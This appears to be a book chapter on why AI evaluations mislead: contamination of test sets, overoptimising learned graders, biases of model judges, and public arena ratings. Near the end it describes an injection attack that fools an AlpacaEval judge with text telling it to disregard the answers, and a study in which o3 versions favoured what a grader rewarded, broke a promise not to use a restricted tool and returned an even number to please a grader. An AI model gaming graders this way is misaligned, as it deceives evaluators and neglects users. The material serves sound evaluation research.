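Product teams are more likely to contaminate a model with their own logs. Suppose the shop picks 200 eval cases at random from last year's 50,000 tickets, and a colleague who doesn't know about the eval set fine-tunes the model on 20,000 of the same tickets. On average, 80 of the 200 cases will end up in the training data. Running the eval can also leak test cases. If test runs go through the live system, it logs them as customer conversations. An engineer who later collects well-rated conversations for fine-tuning will pick up the test questions and the answers the judge scored highest.

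*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind. The developers drew a logic test and part of their training data from the same pool of questions. Their script checked the other sources for overlaps but skipped this pool because they assumed it was used only for evaluation. Of the 450 test questions, 175 shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Removing them changed the scores of different versions of the model by 0.7 to 22.2 points, so the contamination had also distorted comparisons between versions.

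Test items can also enter the training data through synthetic data. Developers often ask a language model to write practice questions modelled on existing ones. If those are test questions, the practice set contains reworded versions of them.

Finally, a model can learn a test case through reinforcement learning without being shown its answer. The model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If a practice task is a near copy of a test case, such as the same refund dispute with a different customer's name, the model learns by trial and error which resolution the grader accepts. Developers tend to store these tasks apart from their text data, as prompts with grading code, so a search of the text alone will miss them.

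### Cursor's own codebase

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents and scores models on its own benchmark, CursorBench. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI. The training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how developers and agents work with code. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

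Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement and relied on outside benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It also removed the snapshot from the data for future models and began a larger update of CursorBench.

Cursor says the exact impact is unclear. Training on a snapshot of Cursor's codebase could raise a model's score in two ways. If Cursor's engineers made the change a task asks for before the snapshot, the training data contained the solution. If they made it afterward, the training data still contained the file names, internal functions and coding conventions, which would save the model some searching. Customers who work on their own code would get neither benefit, so the score would overstate what the model can do for them.

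Retraining Grok 4.5 without the snapshot would measure the effect directly, but nobody is likely to pay for that at this scale. A cheaper check would be to score both Grok 4.5 and a model that never saw the snapshot, separating tasks whose solutions are older than the snapshot from those whose solutions are newer. If Grok 4.5 did unusually well only on the older tasks, leaked solutions would be the likely cause. This check would still not detect any advantage from knowing the codebase, since that would help on both older and newer tasks.

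Dropping the score was sensible because nobody knew how much to subtract. But it meant Cursor launched its most capable model without a usable result from the benchmark it had built for its own product.

### How an overlap check works

Brown and colleagues described what became the standard method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. An overlap check of this kind has five steps:

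1. Convert the test cases and training documents to lower case and strip the punctuation, so that differences in formatting don't hide a copy.
2. Split each test case into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of $n$ words. GPT-3's developers used 13 words to filter the training data. In a later audit they used between 8 and 13, depending on the length of a benchmark's questions.
3. Search the training documents for these n-grams.
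4. Ignore n-grams that occur in many documents, since they are probably stock phrases.
5. Cut the matching passages out of the training data. If training has already finished, compare the model's scores on test cases with and without a match.

A bug had left some of the overlapping passages in GPT-3's training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so OpenAI had to compare scores instead.

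The length of the n-grams strongly affects what a search finds. For example, the ticket "My blue kettle arrived on Tuesday without its lid, can you send me a new one?" has 16 words and therefore four 13-word runs. If the training data contain the same ticket with "Monday" instead of "Tuesday", a 13-word search finds nothing, because all four runs include the changed word. A search for five-word runs still finds seven of the twelve, including "my blue kettle arrived on". But another of the seven, "can you send me a", would also turn up in thousands of unrelated tickets.

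Giving rare phrases more weight reduces these false matches. A common choice of weight is $\ln(N/d)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $d$ is the number that contain the phrase. Among 100,000 tickets, a phrase that occurs in 5,000 of them gets a weight of 3.0, and a phrase that occurs in only one gets 11.5. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, used weighted five-word runs to check a small language model that they had built at the carmaker Xpeng. They scored each pair of test question and training document as

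$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{question overlap} + 0.25 \times \text{answer overlap}$$

The developers counted a test question as contaminated if the score reached 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reached 0.5, and settled borderline cases with special rules and by hand. A document that contains a question word for word but not its answer scores only 0.75, so the automatic rule doesn't catch it. This makes some sense for a check on leaked answers, but it also shows how much the measured amount of contamination depends on the threshold.

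Embedding search can find copies that share a meaning but few words. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Yang and colleagues compared the embeddings of their fine-tuning instructions with those of the benchmark questions. If a pair's cosine similarity was above 0.8 (the maximum is 1), a model judge and then a person examined it. The team counted the pair only if both texts meant the same and tested the same thing. They used this method only on the fine-tuning data. On the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data, they relied on matching words, so they could have missed paraphrases there.

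To find out how many contaminated items a check misses, researchers need a model whose contamination they know. For *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), researchers trained three versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch. One version had the normal data, another also had the test texts, and the last had the test texts followed by the evaluation prompts and correct answers. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), contamination raised the scores on every task, but the n-gram check that Meta had used for its Llama 2 models was not effective at finding the contaminated items.

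Checks can also flag far too many questions. According to *SciLitLLM* (2024), GPT-4's developers took three random 50-character strings from each test question and searched the training data for them. They flagged 73% of the questions in a US history exam, but removing those questions barely changed the score. One likely reason is that history exams quote historical documents that many websites reproduce, and finding a quotation in the training data would not give away the answer.

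### Comparing scores with and without the flagged cases

The developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM concluded from such comparisons that contamination had little effect on their results. Yang and colleagues concluded the same about most of their benchmarks, where removing flagged questions changed the score by at most 2.5 points. But such small changes are weaker evidence than they seem.

Suppose the check flags a share $c$ of the cases. The full score then differs from the score on the remaining cases by

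$$\text{full score} - \text{clean score} = c \times (\text{flagged score} - \text{clean score})$$

If the shop's check flags 5% of the eval set, and the assistant does 20 points better on those cases than on the rest, removing them lowers the score by only 1 point. That small drop is reassuring about the total score, but it is little evidence of how strongly the model relies on memory. If the check missed half of the contaminated cases, the "clean" score is also still inflated.

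Flagged and unflagged cases may also differ in difficulty. In the Xpeng results, removing the flagged questions lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 78.6 to 76.9, but raised the score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, from 45.0 to 47.3. Seeing the programming tasks in training probably didn't make the model worse at them. More likely, the flagged tasks were harder or the difference was due to chance. On other benchmarks, harder flagged questions could hide a benefit from contamination.

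### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long random code, that a test's creator puts in every test file. Developers can then remove any document that contains the code from their training data, which is easier than searching for thousands of questions. If the code later turns up in a training set, the creator knows that a test file leaked. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, included a canary string in its task files.

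The method depends on developers applying the filter and on copies keeping the code. Someone who pastes a test question into a forum will rarely paste the code too, and a program that paraphrases questions will omit it. Canaries are more dependable inside a company, which controls both the test data and the training data. The shop could attach one to the log record of every test conversation, outside the text that the assistant reads, and drop those records whenever someone exports logs for fine-tuning.

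### Paraphrased and translated questions

"The lid was missing from the kettle I ordered. Could I get a replacement?" shares no five-word run with the original ticket, but the same answer would work for both. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues showed that paraphrased and translated test questions passed the usual string-matching filters, and that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on such rewrites reached benchmark scores on a par with GPT-4's.

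They did this on purpose, but a German consortium did it by accident in spring 2026 while training Soofi S, an open German and English model with about 30 billion parameters. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) describes how it happened. The consortium wanted to include practice questions in the training data, so it built a dataset called QA-base from paraphrased questions in 25 standard benchmarks, in both languages. It meant to use only each benchmark's training questions, and its program selected these by looking for the label "train".

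One of the benchmarks was GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions with no training split. Hugging Face, which hosts GPQA, labels a dataset's only split "train" by default. The program therefore paraphrased the test questions, including those in the widely used GPQA Diamond subset, and added the paraphrases to the training data in English and German.

QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training (3.3 billion of 6.3 trillion tokens), and GPQA was only part of QA-base. The team tracked its benchmark scores throughout this phase and saw nothing odd. GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, so a team looking for a sudden jump would have missed the contamination. The gain of 11.1 points fell between those of two other benchmarks over the same period, 18.3 points on a programming benchmark and 9.0 on a set of science and mathematics questions.

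A comparison with a similar model would have been more informative. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Soofi S originally scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture. The two were almost level on other tests of knowledge and science. Soofi S was 0.2 points behind on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and 1.2 points ahead on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Much of the GPQA lead therefore probably came from the leak. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the models had different training data and Soofi S also led by 15 points on a set of competition mathematics problems that the leak didn't affect.

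The consortium had published QA-base, and outside readers found the GPQA questions in it shortly after the model's release in July 2026. An audit then found the same mistake in three more benchmarks, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model. Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from the averages of all 16 models they had compared, and the rankings they reported elsewhere stayed the same. The Decoder reports that a consortium member had tested the model on questions it had kept private, and that this confirmed the results.

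The team has since replaced the label rule with a list of approved data for each benchmark, and it now searches its final training data for n-grams from its tests. The approved list addresses the cause, but the n-gram search would probably have missed most of these questions because they were paraphrases.

Translation hides a test question even more thoroughly. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small and medium-sized models on English practice questions plus Arabic translations of test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, then tested them in English. When the training data went from no Arabic test questions to the full set, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral, from 33.2% to 43.1% for Llama, from 22.0% to 28.4% for Gemma and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen. Two detection methods that examine a model's behaviour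 in English mostly failed to detect the contamination.

Some of this gain may come from extra training on multiple-choice exams rather than from remembered answers. The models trained on more Arabic questions also had more training in that format, and the study had no comparison group trained on Arabic questions from outside the test. Gemma started below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it may only have learned to answer in the right format. This explanation is less convincing for Mistral, which gained 11 points from a much higher start.

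The effect also depended on the task. On XQuAD, a test in which the model finds the answer in a given passage, two models' scores improved, one's fluctuated, and Mistral's collapsed with the full set of translations. Memorization helps less here because the passage already contains the answer. The same should hold for a support assistant that answers from retrieved documents, as long as it uses them.

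### Measuring what exposure adds

To measure how much a leak inflates a score, we need to know what the same model would have scored without it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) provides this baseline through an experiment with 2,048 tasks, each involving a database query or a short Python function with one value missing, such as the cutoff in a filter. The model is given a random key and four candidate values, and a private list determines which value belongs to the key. The task doesn't reveal the right value, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess and will be right 25% of the time. Before using a task, Singh ran all four versions of the program to make sure that exactly one passed every hidden test.

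Singh then fine-tuned two adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) for each model and type of task, training each adapter on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't, so the task's difficulty can't explain the difference between the two scores. Singh also tested two altered versions of each task, one reworded and one with the tables, columns or data fields renamed.

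| Model and task type | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain on the exact task | Gain after paraphrase | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points | 7.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points | 10.3 points | 5.6 points |
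| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |

All twelve gains are statistically significant, but they are small compared with the 75 points that perfect memory would have added, even though each adapter was trained on every answer 64 times, in two formats. The gains may be small partly because Singh applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of their normal strength. Their sizes are therefore specific to this experiment, and it would be wrong to subtract them from a real benchmark score.

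Each task keeps its random key in all three versions, so the model can still recognise it after everything else has changed. This makes the gains after paraphrase less surprising. Rewording leaked support tickets doesn't make them new test cases either if names, order numbers and other details stay the same. If the shop fine-tunes on a ticket with order number 48213 and later tests on a rewritten ticket with the same number, the model may link the number to the outcome.

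### How much exposure it takes

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. The models had to write out full solutions. Up to 10 copies barely changed their scores, around 100 copies raised them sharply, and with the most copies the scores reached the maximum.

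The number of copies is easier to interpret as a share of all the training data. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and one copy of the test set has 1.4 million, so ten copies made up about 0.2% of its data and 100 copies about 2%. Few real leaks of a single benchmark would come near 2% of pretraining data, though a leak into a small fine-tuning set easily could.

A model can absorb some of a test long before its pass rate moves. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct solutions, which is lower when the model finds their text more predictable. They fitted the usual formula

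$$L = E + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing used in training and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For clean training data, they estimated $E$ at 3.594. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy of the test got below that. If the formula holds that far out, one copy did more for the loss than any amount of clean training could. But a lower loss on a solution doesn't mean that the model can produce it, and with one copy the models still solved almost nothing.

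Reproducing a long solution from memory is also fragile. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the memorised text at each token, it will reproduce 200 tokens without error only about 13% of the time. An answer of one word or one letter has far fewer chances to go wrong. The fragility of long solutions probably explains why, with 1,000 copies of the test in the training data, raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in the output, from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40, to the level of a clean model.

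Unlike in LeakScale, the gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems. The largest model solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems, however many copies of the originals it had seen. In this test, the model had to produce a whole solution instead of recognising the right one of four values. The models were also too small to solve such problems unaided, so they couldn't have filled the gaps in a partly memorised solution. A more capable model might, and the larger gains in the Arabic experiment suggest that some knowledge of the answers carries over. The rewording results from a 344-million-parameter model therefore offer little reassurance to a product team using a current model.

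### When models forget

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues argued in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) that the danger of contamination in pretraining is overstated. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and included benchmark questions in the training data up to 144 times. When the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which older research had found to be the most efficient use of computing, even a little contamination inflated the scores. With more than five times as much data, the effect of 144 repetitions could vanish. Developers now routinely train on far more data. From the rate at which training overwrites old information, Bordt and colleagues estimated that models such as Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the start of their training.

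Schaeffer and colleagues found much the same for written solutions. When they trained models on new text for up to 16 times the efficient amount, heavily contaminated models became worse at predicting the test solutions, while lightly contaminated ones improved. The copies were spread evenly through the training data, so adding text made the test a smaller share of it. Larger models lost their advantage at lower levels of contamination, partly because they train on more text, which makes the same number of copies a smaller share of the total.

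Further training on related material can also erase some of what a model memorised. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training problems. Predictions of the test solutions improved for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and got worse for models that had seen more. They conjecture that the models learned some mathematics but forgot memorised solutions that had helped their predictions more. A team that fine-tunes a contaminated model could therefore see its benchmark score fall even as the model gets better at the task.

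These studies are compatible with LeakScale once timing and dose are taken into account. Bordt and colleagues trained models on a great deal of new text after or between the leaked questions. Singh trained adapters on each answer 64 times in a short fine-tuning run and tested them immediately afterwards. The total amount of training data can mislead, as Soofi S shows. The model was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter, far above the level at which Bordt and colleagues saw contamination fade. But the GPQA questions came in the last quarter of training, and the team evaluated the model at the end of that phase, so there was little new text to weaken their effect.

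Fine-tuning on a product's own logs meets most of the conditions under which exposure to test items has a large effect. It happens last in training, often repeats each example several times, and uses a small dataset. In the shop example, the 80 leaked tickets are 0.4% of the 20,000 used for fine-tuning. A question that appeared once on a web page early in pretraining probably has very little effect by comparison.

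Developers of a contaminated model may be able to estimate how it would have answered without the leaked data. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) describes a method that trains several copies of the model on the same data in different orders. The copies tend to agree on questions they can answer from general knowledge, but their confidence in a memorised answer varies more, because memorisation depends on when the answer appeared in training. The method multiplies a confident copy's probability for the correct answer by $1 - 2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that probability across the copies. If a copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the corrected probability is 0.48. On models with 3 billion parameters, this correction brought the answers closer to a clean model's than paraphrasing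 the questions did. The shop could afford several fine-tuning runs of a small model, but for a model the size of Grok 4.5 the extra runs would cost more than training it once without the leaked data.

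## Optimising the score of a learned grader (from 2022)

Unseen test cases still need a grader, and a model judge overrates some bad answers. The shop could write 200 new tickets for every comparison and still ship a worse assistant, because its judge gives longer replies higher scores.

### The gold and proxy experiment

To find out when optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers at every stage, and paying people to label that many answers is expensive. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI got around this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by putting a model in the place of the people. Their "gold" grader was a reward model, a language model that has learned from human preferences to give each answer a score. It had 6 billion parameters, and whatever it preferred counted as truly better. The experiment had four steps:

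1. A GPT-3 model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised the answers against the proxy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
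4. The gold model, which had no part in the optimisation, scored the results.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. A team that could see only the proxy score would have thought its answers were still improving.

### How much optimisation is too much

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the optimised model. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, keeping only answers from the top 1% by proxy score amounts to $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6 nats.

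Best-of-$n$ has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of possible answers that score below a given answer, so that a single random answer has a $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers then has the density $nu^{n-1}$, and

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of $\ln u$ under this density is $-1/n$. For $n = 64$, this gives 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats.

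| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ | Chosen answer outscores a fresh one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.80 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.35 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 1.78 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 3.16 | above 99.99% |

The last column is $n/(n+1)$, which *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves is the highest possible win rate. Selection alone produces this figure, because a fresh answer has a one in $n+1$ chance of outscoring all $n$ candidates. A grader that gave every answer a random score would produce the same figure. If the shop's judge picks the best of 64 replies and then prefers the chosen reply to an ordinary one 98% of the time, the shop has learned nothing about quality from that result.

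Beirami and colleagues also show that the KL formula is an upper bound, although many papers had used it as an equality. It is accurate when the same answer rarely comes up twice. If a model says only "yes" or "no", with equal probability, its KL divergence from the original distribution can never exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many answers it samples. The formula would also overstate the divergence for an assistant that mostly chooses among a few stock replies.

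With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score's gain over the original model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors undo the improvement. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. Measured in nats, the divergence at which the gain returns to zero is 4 times the divergence at the peak for best-of-$n$ and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

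Both curves are flat near the top, so stopping early gives up little of the gain. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, but 64 samples give 99% of the maximum gain and 16 give 90%. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, which makes it the more dangerous method. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall.

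Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. The common safeguard of penalising a model for moving away from the original worked no better than stopping early.

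Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodharting, since ordinary noise in the proxy would shrink the gains without reversing them. Their gold model is only a proxy for human judgement, and all their reward models had the same GPT-3 design. If the smaller proxy models shared some of the gold model's errors, the experiment underestimates how much a real proxy differs from human judgement.

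### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods train a model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, and they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted their results well. A quadratic curve in $d$, the best-of-$n$ form, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

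The 2022 experiment had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that, if true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimisation can help only until $K$ reaches the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which means sampling about ten times as many answers. The theory gives this proportion but not the starting value, so a team can't read the right $n$ off the formula.

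To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Growth in line with $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but growth in proportion to $M$ was clearly wrong, at 0.571. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The pattern also held with noisy labels, when a third of them contradicted the gold model. Neither experiment used human labellers, so the curves are more useful for deciding what to plot than for predicting the values a team will find.

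### What model judges reward

Most product teams never train a reward model and rely on a model judge instead. The judge's score can go wrong in the same way, because a team that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones is optimising for that score.

The best-documented weakness of learned graders is their preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a line in the prompt can easily change the result. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

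Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

$$\text{log-odds of a win} = \text{model} + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right) + \text{instruction difficulty}$$

After fitting the regression, they set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. The range of the baseline's win rate shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction takes little work and is worth copying, but it doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If the shop's longer replies win because they include the return address, the regression removes some of the credit they deserve.

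Judges have changed a lot since 2022. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then altered something that should not affect the verdict. They counted how many verdicts changed beyond the number that changed when they repeated the question unaltered. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges, but at most 6 for the five released in 2026.

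GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five 2026 judges penalised them, often rejecting the better answer when it was the padded one. A team that follows the older literature and corrects for a bias towards long answers may therefore be correcting in the wrong direction. Current judges are at least as sensitive as the old ones to an emotional tone or a made-up citation. Some of this sensitivity may be justified, since a made-up citation is a good reason to distrust an answer and an emotional rewrite can make it less clear.

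Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. They cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, so a team might well switch to them. But the order of the answers biased all eight, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts, while two decision models built on it changed 26% and 27%. A bias check on one judge is therefore weak evidence about its replacement, even if the two share a base model. Presenting the answers in both orders and averaging the results removes the position bias but doubles the cost.

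### Judges related to the model they grade

Judges also tend to prefer answers that they or related models wrote. The size of this preference is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out in its review of the field that naive comparisons mix this preference with real differences in quality, and that studies using tasks with checkable answers can separate them.

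A subtler version arises when a team trains a model on the judge's own answers. Suppose the shop asks GPT-4o to write example replies to its tickets, fine-tunes a small model on them, and then uses GPT-4o as the judge. The small model gets higher scores because it has learned GPT-4o's style, which the judge tends to score highly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student model on each set of answers, and used the three original models to judge the students against each other.

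The leakage score is the average percentage by which a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the mean of both teachers' win rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, it was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, this would mean each teacher gave its own student about 62% of the wins. But the score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

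| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The result also depended on how the student learned. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6%, and training on the teacher's preferences between two answers gave 5.2%. Using a few of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt gave −2.7%, so a team that only writes prompts faces little risk from this route.

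Judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82% accuracy. The preference seems to come from habits of style and layout. When the experiment used a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human labels, Li and colleagues reduced a GPT-4 judge's excess errors in favour of its students from 17.8 to 7.3 points by calibrating its scores on held-out cases. Changing the judge's prompt did not help. The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different developer than the model that generated the training data, though the results for different series suggest that an older model from the same family may also work.

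### Answers built to fool a judge

An answer can also win without any merit. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models" to AlpacaEval. These models gave the same text in reply to every instruction, and the best one reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, while the best verified real model at the time had 57.5%.

Simple appeals, such as "Pick me!" or a text praising its own accuracy and relevance, won less than 1% of comparisons. The text that worked imitated the layout of the judge's own form. It included an instruction to disregard the answers above, then a new instruction to output nothing, followed by two empty answers. A judge that processed this as the real form had no basis for preferring either answer and chose the first, which was labelled so that the null model won. This text alone had a win rate of 76.8%. Adding a string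 of odd characters, which the researchers had found by trial and error on ten public instructions, raised the rate to 86.5%.

The attack did not use the benchmark's own instructions, so keeping those secret would not have helped. The text's win rate was 76.9% before the length correction, which raised it slightly because the text was short. The attack is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only read. It matters to the shop even if nobody there cheats, because the judge also reads what customers write. A customer who pastes a web page full of instructions into the chat may change the verdict on the conversation.

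### Models that learn what the grader rewards

None of these cases requires the model being graded to have any belief that a grader exists. Reinforcement learning may change that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, tested whether such training makes a model act on its beliefs about the grader. The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

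They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers computed

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader likes comprehensions}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader dislikes them})$$

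where the rate is how often the code used comprehensions. If the documents had merely drawn attention to comprehensions, both copies would have used more of them and the gap would have stayed near zero. A copy that followed the user would have made the gap negative. The gap grew in the grader's favour from the early to the late versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small throughout.

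The same held for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without it. What the documents said the grader rewarded strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but made little difference for the early version.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that another laboratory had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. This supports the measurement, but the o3 versions were intermediate ones without safety training, so their results do not show how large the effect is in released products.

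In one example from the study, a late version of the model had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model returned 4. If the shop's test harness leaves the judge's criteria where the assistant can read them, the test may measure how well the assistant follows those criteria instead of how it treats customers.

### Public arenas

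Developers can also train a reward model to predict what human voters like, and optimise for its score. On Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, a visitor sends a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Dubois and colleagues called it the largest public human evaluation, but warned that visitors may judge by surface features more than by factual accuracy. The site publishes collections of its conversations and votes, which anyone can use to train a reward model. Aouad and colleagues took their training prompts from one of these collections.

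In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a very high arena rating for Maverick. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that companies choosing a model could not get. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. The arena's operator said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own rules.

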